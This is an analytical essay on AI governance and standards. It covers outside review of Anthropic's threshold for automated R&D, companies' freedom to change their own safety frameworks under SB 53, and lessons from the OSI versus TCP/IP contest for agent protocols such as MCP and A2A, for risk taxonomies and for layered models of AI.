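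The most detailed outside check so far concerns the threshold for automated research. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report put the acceleration of the company's progress below the threshold of a factor of two. METR saw the unredacted version, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article, adds that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's figures, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards the view that the threshold had not been crossed.

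In Anthropic's example, a factor of 1.97 would mean growth of about 76-fold in a year instead of 81-fold. Nobody can measure AI progress that finely, so a yes-or-no threshold depended on a difference smaller than the uncertainty. Outsiders can't settle the question either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

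On 10 November Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. Zinner found the statement in an amended prospectus, the document a company must file with American regulators before selling shares to the public, and found no separate announcement on Anthropic's website. According to the filing, Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it has observed in current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not think the model met the threshold.

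Anthropic must have an outsider review any heavily redacted risk report that covers a model past this threshold. If only future models will pass it, the requirement may not apply yet, although Anthropic has already voluntarily let METR review one section. In this case, securities law, which penalizes misleading statements to investors, was a more immediate reason for disclosure than any AI law.

Less evidence is available on Google DeepMind. In its critique *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk welcomes the 2026 update, which added a "tracked" type of capability level and a stronger security standard, but finds the new governance section thin and the framework still dependent on the company's internal judgement.

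### What a company can change by itself

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect, with a list of changes. No regulator has to agree. Anthropic relaxed one standard just before it had to meet it. Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, no longer required ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders, and Anthropic first switched on its ASL-3 protections eight days later. It argued, perhaps rightly, that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of people getting around the filters, which theft by a few employees would hardly change.

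Since 2025, OpenAI's framework has let the company loosen its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce the change publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully raise overall risk. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its framework rests on similar reasoning about rivals.

SB 53 only slightly limits changes to a developer's framework. A large developer that makes a material change must publish the new framework and its reasons within 30 days, but it can still weaken the safeguards for a threshold. Companies can also choose which promises come under the law. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit SB 53 and the EU code, and it keeps the practices that go beyond legal requirements in its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic also covers SB 53 in compliance documents separate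 from its policy. California could probably fine a company for violating the framework it published under the Act, but it is less clear whether the state could do so for a stricter promise made elsewhere. The Act's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk might cover some of those cases.

A company can also do more than its framework requires. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its framework permits such a pause but did not require this one, and Anthropic can end it without anyone else's approval.

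## Does the history of OSI and TCP/IP carry over to AI?

The history carries over fairly well to the protocols that connect AI agents to tools and to each other, but poorly to risk taxonomies and safety frameworks. An agent can't use a tool unless both follow the same protocol, so each new user makes the protocol more useful to the rest. Taxonomies and safety frameworks don't connect machines, so a company can keep a private list of risks and its models will run just as well. Laws, audits, benchmarks, customers or insurers have to give it a reason to adopt a shared list.

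### The CEIMIA lessons

*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons for AI from four cases: the Internet, nanomaterials, European environmental data, and telecommunications since the telegraph. The paper was written for CEIMIA, a Montreal centre that supports international work on AI policy, with money from Google's charity, Google.org. It concludes that AI rules should be easy to adapt, that governments and companies should agree on definitions and measurements early, that shared systems should rely more on verification than on trust, and that engineers and regulators should work together.

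The advice to agree on standards early is hard to reconcile with OSI, whose committee hurried to write them before commercial practice had settled. Faveri and colleagues' best example is the International Telegraph Convention of 1865, in which twenty nations accepted common rules while their networks were still growing. But by then France and Germany already had working telegraphs, and clerks were copying messages by hand at the borders, so the convention was early only in the sense that few lines existed.

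The nanomaterials case gives better support for agreeing on measurements. In 2011 the European Commission recommended defining a nanomaterial as one in which at least half the particles measure between 1 and 100 nanometres. Laboratories measured the particles with different techniques and classified identical materials differently. An EU project called NanoDefine then spent five years comparing more than 40 techniques and writing procedures for laboratories. AI capability thresholds have a similar weakness, since testers using different methods can disagree about whether the same model has crossed a threshold.

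The main evidence for adaptable rules is INSPIRE, a 2007 directive that required EU countries to share environmental data in common formats. Spain spent €48 million converting its land records, then found that the new format caused problems on modern cloud platforms. Greece and Italy kept one system for domestic use and another for the EU, much as American agencies could buy OSI products and continue to run TCP/IP. The Internet is weaker evidence, because TCP/IP remained dominant after its core became very hard to change.

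The networking record also complicates the last two lessons, on verification and collaboration. Computer products with an official security rating resisted attack no better than others, so verification helps only if it tests the right thing. Faveri and colleagues call OSI's process "top-down", but they also cite Russell's argument that its openness was its fatal flaw. OSI had plenty of collaboration but lacked the working software needed to find out which ideas were worth keeping.

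### Did federal purchasing help TCP/IP win?

Faveri and colleagues write that the American government helped TCP/IP win by adopting it on its own networks and by using its "power of the purse" as a buyer. The federal record supports the first claim, but the second is wrong about the general purchasing rule, GOSIP. GOSIP required agencies to buy OSI products, and when it ended, they could choose TCP/IP but were not required to.

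Public spending helped TCP/IP by paying for software and a network that people could use at once. A similar approach for AI would be to spend public money on free testing tools and add a purchasing rule only after the tools worked. A government that believed purchasing had decided the contest between OSI and TCP/IP might instead try to establish an AI standard by writing it into contracts.

### A plea for simple interfaces

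In the BLOG@CACM post *What Lessons Can We Learn from the Internet for AI/ML Evolution?*, Vint Cerf, who helped design TCP/IP and now works for Google, and Mallik Tatipamula of the equipment maker Ericsson call for a "lowest common denominator" for AI. This would be a few common interfaces that let agents, models and tools from different makers work together. They say TCP/IP beat OSI because it was lightweight and easy to deploy, but they leave out its public funding and head start.

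Cerf and Tatipamula also want an AI counterpart to TCP's retransmission, with backup agents that take over when one fails. But TCP numbers the data it sends, so the receiver can tell when a piece is missing. A language model's false answer arrives complete and may look just like a true one, so there may be no signal for a backup to take over.

Their other proposals include an "IETF for AI", run by no single company or government. For agent protocols, something like it now exists.

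### What the analogy assumes

Anyone who applies the history of OSI and TCP/IP to AI assumes that organisations need a common standard, that its first users gain from it, that it describes working practice, and that somebody can enforce the choice. The table shows whether these assumptions hold for four kinds of AI framework.

| Assumption | Agent protocols | Hazard lists for filters | Broad risk taxonomies | Safety frameworks |
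|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations need a common one | Yes | Only to compare results | No | No |
| First users gain | Yes | Yes | Mostly researchers | Little without a law |
| Working practice exists | Yes | Yes | Partly | For some thresholds |
| Someone can enforce a choice | Large AI companies, in part | Benchmark makers, for their own tests | Nobody | California and the EU, in part |

In CircleID's *Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance*, the consultant Chris McElroy asks whether technical governance is a relevant concept if OpenAI, Google and Meta don't need interoperability standards to function. They mostly don't need them for chatbots. Someone who uses ChatGPT loses nothing when a colleague prefers Claude, whereas two companies with incompatible network protocols in 1985 could not easily exchange data. This probably explains why at least 74 AI risk taxonomies can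 coexist while computer networks converged on one family of protocols.

Mark Datysgeld, a reader of McElroy's article, points out that language models have no equivalent of the internet's root, the master directory for looking up website names. All internet users depend on the root, so whoever runs it has some power over them. Anyone can copy an open language model, retrain it and run it independently. Datysgeld sees possible points of control in the supply of computing power, the main distribution platforms and compliance rules, but doubts that any of them will be strict enough to stop people from getting around them.

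He is probably right about small models that run on an ordinary graphics card, but less convincing about the most capable ones, which only a few companies can afford to train. California and the EU can identify and regulate those companies, though neither can do the same for everyone who runs a copied model.

Safety frameworks also had to describe dangers before anyone had built the models that might pose them, much as OSI's committee had to guess at the session layer. Developers have since had a model to test for only some of the frameworks' thresholds, such as OpenAI's for cyberattacks.

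### The protocols that connect agents

Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to connect AI applications to outside tools and data. Connecting ten applications to fifty tools separately would require 500 pieces of software. With MCP, each application and each tool needs only one, for a total of 60. Even the first users benefit, because a firm that writes an MCP server for its own database can use it with a single application.

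Two engineers built the first version of MCP in a few months, according to *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026). The project adopted formal rules for changing the protocol only in July 2025, when it already had users who could report what was wrong with it. ISO had formal procedures in place before OSI had users.

Soria Parra and Delimarsky, who lead the project, count more than 700 million downloads of MCP's software kits in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from about 90 million a month a year earlier. Download counts overstate the number of users because automated systems fetch the same kit repeatedly. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot, 2026) found 33,319 MCP-related projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, with growth peaking in March 2026. Both findings could hold if developers are starting fewer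 new projects but using existing ones more. ChatGPT users' calls to tools through MCP reached 98 times their January level in August, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026), though the size of that multiple partly reflects a low starting point.

Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) instead lets agents from different makers pass work to one another. Each agent publishes an "agent card" that lists what it can do and how to contact it, so other agents can find it and delegate tasks to it. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) reports more than 150 supporting organisations and built-in support in Google's, Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. The evidence of use is weaker than for MCP, because these figures come from the project itself and organisations can support a protocol without using it much.

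Neither MCP nor A2A belongs to its inventor any more. Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation, in December 2025, and A2A joined in August 2026. By October, the foundation had 305 member organisations (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). One of the newest was NIST, the agency behind GOSIP. MCP's maintainers have since moved to two planned releases a year, as Delimarsky and Soria Parra (2026) explain in *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*. The Linux Foundation's *AGNTCon + MCPCon Europe* conference also offered an exam for a certificate in MCP.

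The IETF and W3C, which set standards for the Internet and the web, also work on AI. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, found less duplication between the two than one might expect. So far they are mostly dividing up the work, which makes a contest like the one between OSI and TCP/IP less likely.

### MCP's installed base

MCP already has trouble replacing its own earlier versions. Until July 2026, an application began by agreeing on a version with the server, which could then open a numbered session. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes*, a later request failed if it reached a server that did not recognise the session. Under the new version, each request carries everything needed to process it, so a load balancer can send it to any server. This change resembles a move from virtual circuits to datagrams. MCP's designers also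 put more of the optional features into separate extensions, which keeps the core small, as Cerf and Tatipamula would like.

Old and new versions of MCP don't work together unless one side supports both. In *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sent test requests to the same 1,000 servers from MCP's official registry in October and November. In November, they could tell which version 549 of the servers used. Most of the others required a login or did not respond.

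| Version offered | October | November |
|---|---|---|
| Old only | 499 | 400 |
| Both | 98 | 123 |
| New only | 29 | 26 |
| Share offering only the old version | 80% | 73% |

Much of the apparent progress came from old servers that could no longer be read in November. Of the 422 servers that offered only the old version in October and were still readable in November, 27 (6.4 per cent) had added the new one. At that rate, half of them would have it after about ten months. But 16 of the 27 belonged to a single domain. Without that domain, the monthly rate falls to 2.7 per cent, and reaching half would take about two years.

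Two measurements a month apart are a weak basis for a forecast, but even the slower rate would be much faster than the spread of IPv6. MCP has the advantage that a few companies run the most popular AI applications and could push server owners to update by dropping the old version. Those companies have little reason to do so yet. The specification sets no date for retiring old versions, and Wang and colleagues advise applications that want to reach most servers to keep supporting them. The Agentic AI Foundation also lacks the control that let DARPA set a switchover date for the whole ARPANET.

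### What could replace network effects

Taxonomies and safety frameworks need some other incentive. Laws are the clearest one, since California already requires large developers to publish a framework. Benchmarks are a weaker one, because a developer whose model scores badly in a published hazard category has a reason to learn that category. Auditors can spread a vocabulary by asking every client the same questions.

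Customers could matter as much as any of these. Yoo (2026), in *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack*, points out that an AI product usually involves several companies. One supplies data, another trains the model, a third adapts it and a fourth sells the result. The seller bears most of the liability when the product fails, so it has a strong reason to ask its suppliers what data they used and how they tested. Yoo thinks these questions would also make AI safer.

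He is probably right about ordinary reliability. A hospital that buys a diagnostic program wants to know whether the training data included patients like its own. It has much less reason to ask whether the underlying model could help a stranger make a weapon, the kind of danger safety frameworks cover. The people at risk from those dangers are mostly not customers, so a law is more likely to protect them.

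Insurers might ask both kinds of question, because they have to compare applicants before setting a price. At least one company, Armilla AI, already sells assessments and insurance for AI products. Its head of AI policy, Philip Dawson, is one of the four people who wrote the CEIMIA study, according to a note to their article *Learning from Past Successes and Failures to Guide AI Interoperability* (2025). There is no good evidence yet that insurers' questions have changed what AI developers do.

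### Layered models of AI

Several writers have proposed layered models for AI. Urs Gasser and Virgilio Almeida's 2017 model for AI governance has a technical layer, an ethical layer, and a social and legal layer. *Understanding Global AI Governance Through a Three-Layer Framework* (Sabbah and Uziel, 2026) adapts an older layered model of the Internet. Its infrastructure layer contains chips and data centres, its logical layer contains models and protocols such as MCP, and its social layer contains applications and their users.

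Sabbah and Uziel, who work for Israel's National Digital Agency, use the layers to sort laws. California's law on advanced models belongs to the logical layer, while the EU's rules for high-risk uses belong mostly to the social layer, which helps a reader see that the two regulate different things. But in practice the layers are categories of subjects, and they don't work like OSI's, which let engineers redesign one layer without disturbing the next. Sabbah and Uziel acknowledge that a rule about fair outcomes in the social layer may force a developer to change the training data in the logical layer, and that Amazon, Google and Microsoft operate in all three layers.

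They name no organisation that has adopted their framework, and they invite readers to suggest changes. Officials use the phrase "AI stack", which appears in the American government's AI Action Plan, but they and others don't agree on what the stack contains. IBM's version, for example, has five layers, including one for monitoring. Yoo's division by role has a better claim to practical use, because the EU's AI Act already gives different duties to the companies that provide, distribute and deploy a system. The law made these distinctions before Yoo wrote about them, so his model describes practice and has not yet shaped it.

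Engineers have also proposed layered models for AI agents, but they disagree about where MCP belongs. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) adds layers 8 and 9 above the web's protocols and places both MCP and A2A in layer 8. *AONA* (2026) also puts them together, in an "Interconnection Layer" with another layer above it. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) separates them, with one layer for connecting agents to tools (MCP) and another for connecting agents to each other (A2A). *Agent-OSI* (2026) proposes six layers on top of TCP/IP, but those layers sometimes have to bypass one another for security and payments.

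Agent developers can ignore all four proposals, since MCP and A2A work without them. The A2A project distinguishes the protocols by calling MCP "vertical" and A2A "horizontal", which is probably all the explanation most developers need.

### What to expect from each kind of framework

If the largest AI companies keep supporting MCP, it will probably remain the usual way to connect agents to tools even after a better one appears. A rival would have a realistic chance only if it worked with existing MCP servers or did something MCP cannot. A2A's future is less certain because it depends on companies letting their agents communicate with other companies' agents. If most firms keep their agents in-house, they can connect them without A2A.

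Hazard lists such as MLCommons' will probably keep spreading without a legal mandate as long as developers can build the categories into filters and tests. They will lose value quickly if nobody updates them. A list that covers only harmful answers will also miss much of what can go wrong when agents take actions, so its maintainers would have to add categories for actions or leave them to another list.

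Broad risk taxonomies will probably keep multiplying if nothing rewards companies for sharing one. Researchers could manage by using crosswalks between them, but adding up incidents from several countries would be awkward. If a regulator required incident reports to use one set of categories, those categories would have a good chance of becoming the common vocabulary, as the SAE driving levels did after the American regulator adopted them. They would have to be precise enough for two people to classify the same incident in the same way.

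For safety frameworks, much depends on whether tests come before mandates. As long as laws require a framework but let each developer choose its thresholds, companies will probably use the same terms, such as "capability threshold", but mean different things by them. If legislators set a common threshold that nobody can measure reliably, the result will probably be arguments over wording, like those between the Orange Book's evaluators and vendors, or purchases and paperwork that change little, as with GOSIP. A common threshold would be more likely to work if outside evaluators had already repeated the test on several companies' models and obtained similar results.

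Layered models of AI will probably matter only as vocabulary, and only if people start using the same layer names to settle practical questions, such as which company must fix a fault. For now, a contract can settle this by naming the companies.
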